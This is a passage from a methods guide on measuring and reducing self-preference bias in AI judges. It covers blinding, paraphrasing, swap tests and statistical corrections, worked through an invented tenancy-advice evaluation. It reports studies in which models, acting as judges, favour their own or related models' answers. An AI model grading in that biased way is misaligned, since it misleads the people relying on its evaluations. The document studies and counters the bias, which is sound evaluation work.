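As in the translation tests, the measure overstates the bias a little because the outside judges favour themselves too. If all eight judges promote themselves by the same amount, each pushes a rival down by a seventh of that amount on average. The measured bias is then 8/7 of the real one, so +1.22 would correspond to about +1.07.

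The bias didn't depend on the five criteria. For 100 of the questions, chosen at random, the judges ranked the answers on overall quality alone, and the average was +1.26.

Ansari and colleagues also ran 200 simulated consultations, in which each of the eight models played the doctor. Mistral Small 3.1 played every patient. No tested model or judge came from its family, so no doctor was paired with a patient from its own model family. The judges ranked the consultations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, and showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

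Qwen3.5 122B's results show why the choice of measure matters. At every length, the model ranked its own consultations higher than the outside judges did. But the share of rivals it placed below itself fell from 72.6% after two turns to 29.9% after eight, as its overall rank fell from first to last. Taken alone, that drop in share could be mistaken for growing fairness.

The study doesn't establish whose rankings were right, because the blinded review by physicians was still incomplete. Sol may have recognised real strengths in its answers that seven other models missed. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once per condition, so some differences between judges could change on a second run.

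### Why hiding names made so little difference

For 200 of the questions, the judges also ranked the same answers with the names showing. They favoured their own answers slightly less this way, with an average bias of +1.15, compared with +1.24 on the same questions with names hidden. The difference is about 8% of the bias, and only Opus 5's reduction was statistically significant after correction for testing eight judges separately. Some judges may compensate when they see their own name, but the experiment didn't test that.

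Removing the author's name from an answer doesn't change its wording, layout, length or choice of evidence, and a judge can favour these without recognising the author. If a model's standard for a good clinical answer includes citing guidelines, for example, it will tend to cite them as a writer and, as a judge, give higher scores to answers that do.

The tenancy team should still hide the names. It takes almost no effort, and a lawyer with strong opinions about A's developer may react to a name more than these models did. But hiding names doesn't make A an acceptable judge of its own replies.

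### Material around the answer

A judge can also react to text that isn't part of the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, read the supposed views of six named people, and answer again. The six views were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once alongside the views. Four small open-weight models both answered and judged, using 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the answers on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

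The views changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a classifier's estimate of how far the answers supported a particular wrong claim rose from 14% without views to 33% after six wrong ones. The views also changed the ratings of identical answers, in different directions for different judges. Mistral 7B tended to rate the same answer higher next to correct views and lower next to wrong ones. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and both OpenAI models did the reverse. Qwen2.5's ratings hardly changed, although they followed Mistral's pattern on the other two benchmarks.

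Guerra and colleagues estimate these shifts on a statistical scale, not in rating points, so it is hard to tell how much they would change the scores, but their direction is enough to worry the tenancy team. If the judge reads a summary full of warnings before it reads A's reply, the warnings might make the reply seem more cautious by association or less cautious by comparison. Nobody could predict which without testing that judge. Averaging several judges' scores could cancel some of the shifts, but it would also hide them.

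### Paraphrasing to hide the author

If style reveals which model wrote a reply, having another model rewrite every reply before grading would remove only some of the clues. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Version of the text | Classifier's accuracy |
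|---|---|
| Original | About 97% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Only summarising hid much of the evidence of authorship, but a summary omits content a grader needs. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each version, using 10,000 texts per chatbot, so these figures measure how much evidence remains. An ordinary judge would notice far less of it.

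Experiments with judges have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used multiple-choice questions about long passages, with a short reason for each answer, and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made the judges less likely to recognise their answers and more likely to choose the correct one. Mistral Small went from 26.8% correct to 33.5%, and three other judges in the same comparison gained about three percentage points each. Thirty human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers.

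Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but both it and self-recognition rose. Once the styles matched, the judges apparently chose the answer whose content fit their own conclusions. Paraphrasing can't fix that, because the error comes from the judge's conclusion about which answer is right.

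Some of the bias in this set-up may not have been self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran it with three judges, using their control in which another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's own. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers over their own by about seven points. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured itself, by 6.5 points.

Removing style worked better on code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used a program to delete comments and other documentation, standardise the layout and rename variables. The code still passed the same tests. Before the clean-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solutions over DeepSeek-V3's 11.8 percentage points more often than a neutral judge did. Afterwards, it chose them 1.1 points less often than the judge. Much of the original preference was for documented code, which Haiku also favoured when judging other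 models' work. A trained classifier could still identify GPT-5's cleaned code 93–96% of the time.

A program can confirm that rewritten code still does the same thing, but no comparable check exists for advice, and rewriting changes more than the surface. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal narratives before and after models revised them. The features shifted by an average of 1.16 standard deviations when models were asked only to rewrite the text and 1.11 when asked to improve it. They still shifted by 0.76 when models were told to keep the author's voice.

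This rules out paraphrasing as the tenancy team's main method, because how cautious a reply sounds often depends on small choices of wording. "You could lose your home if you stop paying" and "Stopping payment puts your home at risk" mean roughly the same, but a grader might score them differently, and a paraphraser would make thousands of such changes. It might also make the replies in the two conditions more alike and erase a real difference.

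It is safer to use a program with fixed rules that turns every reply into plain text, without bold type, headings or bullet points. This removes a strong clue, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify the chatbot 73% of the time from formatting alone. The team could also have an unrelated model paraphrase a sample of replies, then have the grader score both versions. If A's lead over B disappears in the paraphrases, somebody should read the pairs to find out whether the grader was rewarding style or the paraphraser had changed the advice.

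### When a reply reveals its condition

Suppose A writes, "The housing officer's letter of 12 March warns you about this." Only the summary mentions that letter, so any grader can tell the reply comes from the long-file condition.

Replacing such details with a vague phrase like "a document warns you about this" still reveals the condition, because replies in the other condition don't mention documents at all. Deleting the sentence would remove the reason for the warning, which may be the best part of the advice. The lawyer's rubric also gives points for warnings about risks documented in the file.

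It helps to split the grading between two graders. One has the file and checks whether it supports each warning. The other scores caution and sees only the actions the reply recommends, such as "keep paying the full rent until you have seen an adviser". A person who doesn't know the purpose of the test can copy these out. The second grader doesn't see the reply's tone, so the team should describe the result as the caution of the recommended actions.

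Sometimes the team can choose a comparison in which both sets of replies contain details. If the team compares replies that follow A's own summary with replies that follow the lawyer's summary, both sets will cite letters and dates. A grader who hasn't read either summary will find the two sets much harder to tell apart.

The team can also measure how much graders react to file details. It takes 50 replies from the short-description condition and adds a harmless fact from the file to each, such as the date of the tenancy agreement. One set of graders scores the originals and another scores the altered replies. Suppose the originals average 5.5 for caution and the altered replies 5.9. In the invented results above, the lawyer's summary raised A's caution score from 5.5 to 6.4, so the graders' reaction to file details could account for 0.4 of those 0.9 points.

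### When the grader needs the context

Withholding too much from graders makes grading worse. Guerra and colleagues had their four open-weight judges rate answers known to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.3. When they could see it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. A grader who hasn't seen the tenancy file can't tell whether A has the notice period right or has invented a letter.

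The solution is to give graders the same reference material for every reply. The lawyer can prepare a fact sheet and an answer key for graders to use whether or not the reply followed the long file. Graders shouldn't see the summary that A read unless the team wants to know how faithfully A used it.

For some behaviours, graders need to see the context. They can't tell whether a model gave in to a user's pressure without reading what the user said. In Ansari and colleagues' consultations, the judges read the patient's turns but scored only the doctor's. In such cases, the team can still hide the text's author and the hypothesis from graders, and it should show them equally long stretches of conversation from each condition.

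When it isn't clear whether the context helps or misleads, graders can score each reply twice, first without the context and then with it, leaving the first score unchanged. Guerra and colleagues suggest this for future judges. The team should decide beforehand which score is its main result, or it may be tempted to choose the one it likes.

### A procedure for the tenancy test

1. Someone who won't grade gives each reply a random code and keeps the list that links codes to models and conditions.
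2. A program strips model names, file names, time stamps and formatting from all replies by the same rules.
3. The replies from both models and both conditions go into one pile, in a different random order for each grader. If a lawyer marked all the long-file replies in the morning and the rest after lunch, fatigue could look like an effect of the file.
4. The unrelated judge gets each reply in a new session, with only the question, the rubric and the shared reference material.
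5. After the scores are final, each grader guesses who wrote each reply and which condition it came from, and gives a reason.
6. The team publishes the success rates of these guesses next to the scores.

The guesses come last because asking for them earlier would make graders think about authorship while they score. The list of possible authors also needs its own random order. In an early version of their experiment, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most judges guessed with 86–99% accuracy just by matching positions.

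A plain percentage of correct guesses can mislead. Barkhordar and Thapa showed models one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. GPT-5 never said yes in 1,668 attempts. Since two-thirds of the solutions were by other models, it was right 61–66% of the time without recognising anything (it lost a few points by declining to answer). They recommend balanced accuracy, which for the tenancy test would be:

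balanced accuracy = (share of A's replies identified as A's + share of other replies identified as not A's) / 2

A grader who always answers "not A" scores 50% on this measure, the same as one who tosses a coin. All five models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested scored between 49% and 58%. Most were small or fast models, so stronger judges may do better.

A rate far below 50% also means that the blinding has failed. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to identify which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It could tell the two styles apart but attached the wrong names to them, perhaps because it associated Claude models with documented code. A grader like that could still consistently favour one author while mistaking it for the other.

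Twenty questions are too few for this check. With 20 replies per condition, the margin of error on balanced accuracy is about 15 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 200 replies per condition. The team could collect ten replies to each question, but replies to the same question resemble each other, so each would add somewhat less information than a reply to a new question.

The graders' reasons for their guesses matter as much as how often they guess correctly. If the long file does make A more cautious, a grader can beat chance without any leak by guessing "long file" whenever a reply sounds cautious. If the graders instead give "mentions the housing officer's letter" as their reason, the team should score those replies with the split method and see whether the gap between the conditions changes.

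A rate of 50% shows that the graders couldn't identify the authors or the conditions, but it doesn't show that their scores were fair. In the preference leakage experiments, judges couldn't recognise the answers of models trained on their own output, but favoured those answers anyway.

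## Measuring the contamination that remains

Graders who can't tell who wrote a reply may still favour one author, so the tenancy team also has to check the scores for bias. It can run a *swap test*, which reruns the evaluation with a different generator or judge to see whether the result changes.

### The swap test

Suppose the team wants to compare A's and B's accuracy on tenancy law, scored from 0 to 100. It keeps the versions and settings of A and B fixed throughout and makes three changes:

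1. **Change the generator.** Another model writes a new set of questions and reference answers from the same instructions and source texts. A and B answer them, and the original judge marks the answers.
2. **Change the judge.** A new judge marks the saved answers to the original questions. Collecting new answers would add random differences that have nothing to do with the judge.
3. **Change both.** The new judge marks the answers to the new questions. This can reveal a bias that grows when one model does both jobs.

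Xu and colleagues used a similar design in their translation study and also had each model judge translations of human-written texts. The models showed self-bias there too.

In this invented example, A and B each write 200 questions, and a judge unrelated to either marks the answers.

| Writer of the questions | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 69 | +9 |
| B | 70 | 73 | −3 |

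Each model wins on its own questions. If writing the questions helps both models equally, A's lead is too high by some amount on A's set and too low by the same amount on B's. Averaging the two leads cancels the advantage, and half the difference between them measures it:

average lead = [9 + (−3)] / 2 = 3

own-material advantage = [9 − (−3)] / 2 = 6

The team can't tell from two question sets whether both models have the same advantage on their own questions, so it adds a third set written by a generator unrelated to A or B. A leads by 2 points on this set and by 9 on its own questions, but trails by 3 on B's. Compared with the third set, A gains 9 − 2 = 7 points on its own questions and B gains 2 − (−3) = 5 on its own.

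These figures measure changes in the lead, so they can't separate A's gains from B's losses. A wrong answer key can cause both. The advantage may also reflect a real strength, for example if A knows more about eviction and writes more questions about it. The team would then need to find out how often tenants ask about eviction.

Chance could also explain part of the result. For each question, the team subtracts B's score from A's. Suppose the standard deviation of these paired differences is 40 points. Then:

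standard error of one lead = 40 / √200 = 2.83

standard error of the advantage = √(2.83² + 2.83²) / 2 = 2.0

The 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about 2 to 10 points, so the team has good evidence that authorship matters. The average lead of 3 has the same standard error and an interval of about −1 to 7, so the team can't say which model is better. The separate advantages of 7 and 5 are less certain because each is a full difference between two leads, with a standard error of 4. The team would need 800 questions per set to reduce that to 2.

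These margins treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two kinds of accuracy need different calculations. Neither margin would include the uncertainty from the choice of generators, and three generators are too few to represent all the models that could have written the test.

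### Why A's high score proves nothing by itself

Model A scored 78 on its own questions and 70 on model B's, but these scores alone don't show an advantage because A's questions could be easier, as in *UniCode*.

B's scores help to separate the two causes. B scores four points higher on its own set, while A scores eight points higher on its own. If writing the questions helps both models equally, it adds six points to each model's score on its own set. A's other two points come from its questions being easier, and B gains only four because its questions are harder by the same two points.

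### Adding the judge

The team can now have A and B mark the same saved answers. The table shows A's lead in each combination.

| Writer of the questions | Unrelated judge | A as judge | B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | +2 | +6 | −1 |
| A | +9 | +17 | +6 |
| B | −3 | +1 | −10 |

A question set that is equally hard for both models doesn't affect the lead, and neither does a judge that is equally strict with both. A change in the lead points to an *interaction*, where the effect of one choice depends on another. In the left column, A's lead rises from 2 to 9 when A writes the questions, which shows an interaction between target and generator. In the top row, the lead rises from 2 to 6 when A judges, which shows an interaction between target and judge.

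If these effects added up, A would lead by 2 + 7 + 4 = 13 points when it both wrote the questions and judged the answers, but it leads by 17. The extra four points are a three-way interaction between target, generator and judge, which here means that A favours itself more as a judge when it also wrote the questions. B gains an extra four points in the same way.

The calculation needs the unrelated generator and judge. If only A and B filled those roles, the team could not distinguish the extra points for doing both jobs from slightly larger advantages for each job. The calculation also needs a lot of data because it combines four leads. If their errors were independent, its standard error would be 5.7 points with 200 questions per set, and the team would need 1,600 questions per set to reduce it to 2 points. The real error should be smaller because the judges mark the same answers.

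More questions won't remove a judge's own bias. With A as the only judge and questions from the unrelated model, the measured lead would settle at around 6 however many questions the team added. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied this limit using 350,000 judgments of systems that answered open-ended questions. The measure was reliability, the share of variation in the systems' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can't exceed:

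maximum reliability = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from system-by-judge interactions)

On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the maximum was 0.80 with current judges and 0.60 when the panel also included weak and outdated ones. On the other three sets, it was between 0.83 and 0.93 with current judges, so using a single judge isn't always a serious limitation.

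Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one raised the maximum to 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators using this method need to show every pair in both orders. A maximum of 0.99 also doesn't prove the judges were fair, because a preference they all share produces no disagreement.

### Why related judges offer weak reassurance

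Suppose the team checks A's verdicts with A-mini, and both judges put A six points ahead on the unrelated questions, while the unrelated judge puts A only two points ahead. The two related judges agree because they have the same bias.

Anand repeated the experiment with five open-weight judges and adjusted for how each used the scale. Judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. But Kohli found with the panel of nine that even judges from different families share many errors.

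Running the same judge again is weaker still. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on analysing model ratings, explains that the effects of a particular prompt and model stay the same from run to run. Consistent results therefore support conclusions only about that prompt and model. Stored responses can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In Anand's experiment, the service that relayed requests initially returned the earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats.

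### Estimating several biases together

With many graders and models, comparing leads by hand becomes impractical. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical model that estimates the graders' biases and the target models' quality together. In its simplest form for this problem:

underlying score = overall average + grader's strictness + target model's quality + extra for this grader with this model

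The last term is the interaction between judge and target. The method treats each mark from 1 to 10 as a range on a continuous underlying scale and estimates where each range begins and ends. A step from 5 to 6 can therefore represent a larger difference in quality than a step from 9 to 10. The method is also Bayesian, so it combines the data with starting assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be and gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

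A version for several graders treats people and models as two groups and estimates the average difference between them, while allowing for some graders being stricter than others. This helps when each lawyer has marked only a few replies, but with only two lawyers we would learn little about how much lawyers in general differ.

Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data, so their results demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are. In one example, people and model judges agree less than expected by chance, according to Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement. Most of the disagreement disappears once the researchers adjust for how strict each grader usually is. A low alpha wouldn't distinguish a judge that marks erratically from one that is always two points stricter than the lawyer, even though the consistently strict judge would do little harm to a comparison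 of A and B.

The paper also recommends deciding beforehand which differences are too small to matter. Suppose the tenancy team sets that range at −2 to 2 points and estimates an own-material advantage of 1, with an interval of −3 to 5. The team hasn't found a clear bias, but it can't rule out one large enough to matter, because the interval extends beyond the range it set.

### What human scores add

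Without a trusted reference, an interaction shows that two judges favour different models but not which judge is right. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores for this purpose. Leaving out a small adjustment for each grading criterion, their model is:

judge's score = judge's strictness + *β* × human score + *γ* if the answer is the judge's own + *λ* if it comes from a relative

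Here, *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, *γ* is its self-bias and *λ* its family bias. Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other model's. If people instead give the judge's answers an average of 0.3 and the other model's 0.6, the judge gives them averages of 0.49 and 0.48. These scores look impartial, although the judge's self-bias is still 0.25.

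The researchers tested nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Each answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored every answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

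The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the self-bias.

The estimates depend on the human scores being accurate. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, the estimates of self-bias may include them. The statistical model also assumes that people and judges share other preferences, such as for longer answers. Adjusting for length hardly changed the results. They were also similar when the researchers used scores from another model family as the reference and excluded that family from the analysis.

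Human labels can also correct the final scores, but one correction may not work for every target model. Recall the stronger judge related to A, which passed 95% of the criteria that either model met (*s*) but also 35% of A's failures and 5% of B's (*f*). Rearranging the earlier formula for a model's expected score gives:

corrected score = (judge's score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
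| Criteria really met | 70% | 75% |
| Judge's score | 77% | 72.5% |
| Corrected with separate false-pass rates | 70% | 75% |
| Corrected with a shared rate of 20% | 76% | 70% |

The shared correction widens A's false lead from 4.5 points to 6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any correction they share between models. But separate corrections need enough data. If the lawyer's sample contains only 15 failures by A, the estimate of A's 35% false-pass rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes confidence intervals that include both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test questions.

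### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to give the judge two equally good answers and see whether it prefers its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models this way on 100 open-ended tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

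Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A vote for its own answer counted only if the model chose that answer both times. For a baseline, the model compared pairs of other models' answers, with one answer in each pair designated as the target:

self-preference = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − share of baseline pairs in which it chose the target both times

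| Judge | Own answer | Baseline target | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three showed no significant preference. Models that wrote better answers did not tend to judge more fairly, so the team can't choose a judge by its benchmark scores alone.

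The baseline corrects for judges that change their choice when the order changes. It probably doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will often choose its own, while an arbitrary target in the baseline is as likely to be the shorter answer as the longer one. LongCat's 30.7 points may therefore include a general preference for the style it writes in. Roytburg and colleagues' test, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's, addresses shared errors but doesn't remove this preference either.

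The standard for judging answers equal in quality is also uncertain. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly good given that the researchers chose difficult cases. But two of the tested models were Gemma models, from the same developer as Gemini, so any bias Gemini has toward related models could have affected which of their answers counted as equal.

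Scoring the answers with this method cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scoring. The tenancy team could use the method to screen candidate judges, then have lawyers confirm that a sample of the pairs are equal.

### Testing repeated rounds

To find out whether A's rising caution comes from its summaries, the team can run the monthly test in three versions. In one, A updates its summary from its own replies. In another, A gets its first summary every month without changes. In the last, it gets the lawyer's summary every month. With invented results:

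| What A reads | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own updated summary | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Its own first summary, frozen | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Lawyer's summary, frozen | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The bottom two rows differ by about 1.1 points, as in the team's earlier comparison of the two summaries. The gap that opens between the top two rows comes from the updates. A's score rises by 0.9 points with updates and by 0.1 without them, so the updates account for 0.8 points of the rise. The simple model of repeated rounds predicts this growth when a model's lean feeds back into its context.

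One chain of updates could drift by chance, so the team should run perhaps ten for each version, all starting from the same first summary. It should compare averages across chains rather than treat twenty questions in one chain as twenty independent tests. If new letters arrive during the experiment, an outside writer should prepare a factual addition that A receives in all three versions. Otherwise the frozen versions would also contain less information.

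The team can add a version in which an unrelated model updates the summary from A's replies. If caution still rises as quickly, the cause is probably that the replies return to the context, not how A summarises them.

### What to report

Anand also checked what papers disclose when they compare systems using a model judge. About 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version and 16% controlled the order of the answers. Just under half reported any uncertainty. Those figures don't cover who wrote the questions, summaries or rubrics, which readers also need to know. The team should publish:

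- the model or person in every role, with exact versions, providers, dates and any known lineage
- all prompts and settings, along with the questions, summaries, rubrics and answer keys, unless publishing them would spoil the test for later use
- each target model's score for every combination of generator and judge, before any averaging
- confidence intervals, with a note on whether they cover only the choice of questions or also repeat runs, judges and human labels
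- the human-checked sample, including how the team chose it, how many replies came from each target model, whether the graders were blinded, and the judge's error rates for each model
- both raw and corrected scores, if the team made a correction

The team should also keep full records of the target models' answers and the judge's verdicts, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. Others can then regrade the same answers.

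### If the budget allows only one or two checks

The network does not say which practices evaluators should prioritise when money is short. For contamination from a model's own outputs, the choice depends on whether the target model or a related model still has another role in the evaluation, such as writing or grading it.

If model A still wrote or graded any part of the test, the team should rerun it with all of A's material and grading replaced at once. This takes only one extra run and shows whether the result depends on A's involvement, but not which of A's roles caused the change. For example, if A's lead over model B falls from 9 points to 2, the team can report the 2-point lead without knowing how much of the drop came from replacing A's questions.

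If A has no second role, or if the team can do another check, **a lawyer should mark a blinded sample of replies**, with equal numbers from A and B. The judge's favouritism towards A is the average of its marks minus the lawyer's on A's replies, less the same average for B's. Suppose the lawyer marks 50 replies from each model on the 10-point scale, and the differences between the judge's marks and the lawyer's have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The estimate of favouritism then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.3 points. This is precise enough to detect a bias of one point, but could easily miss a bias of 0.3.
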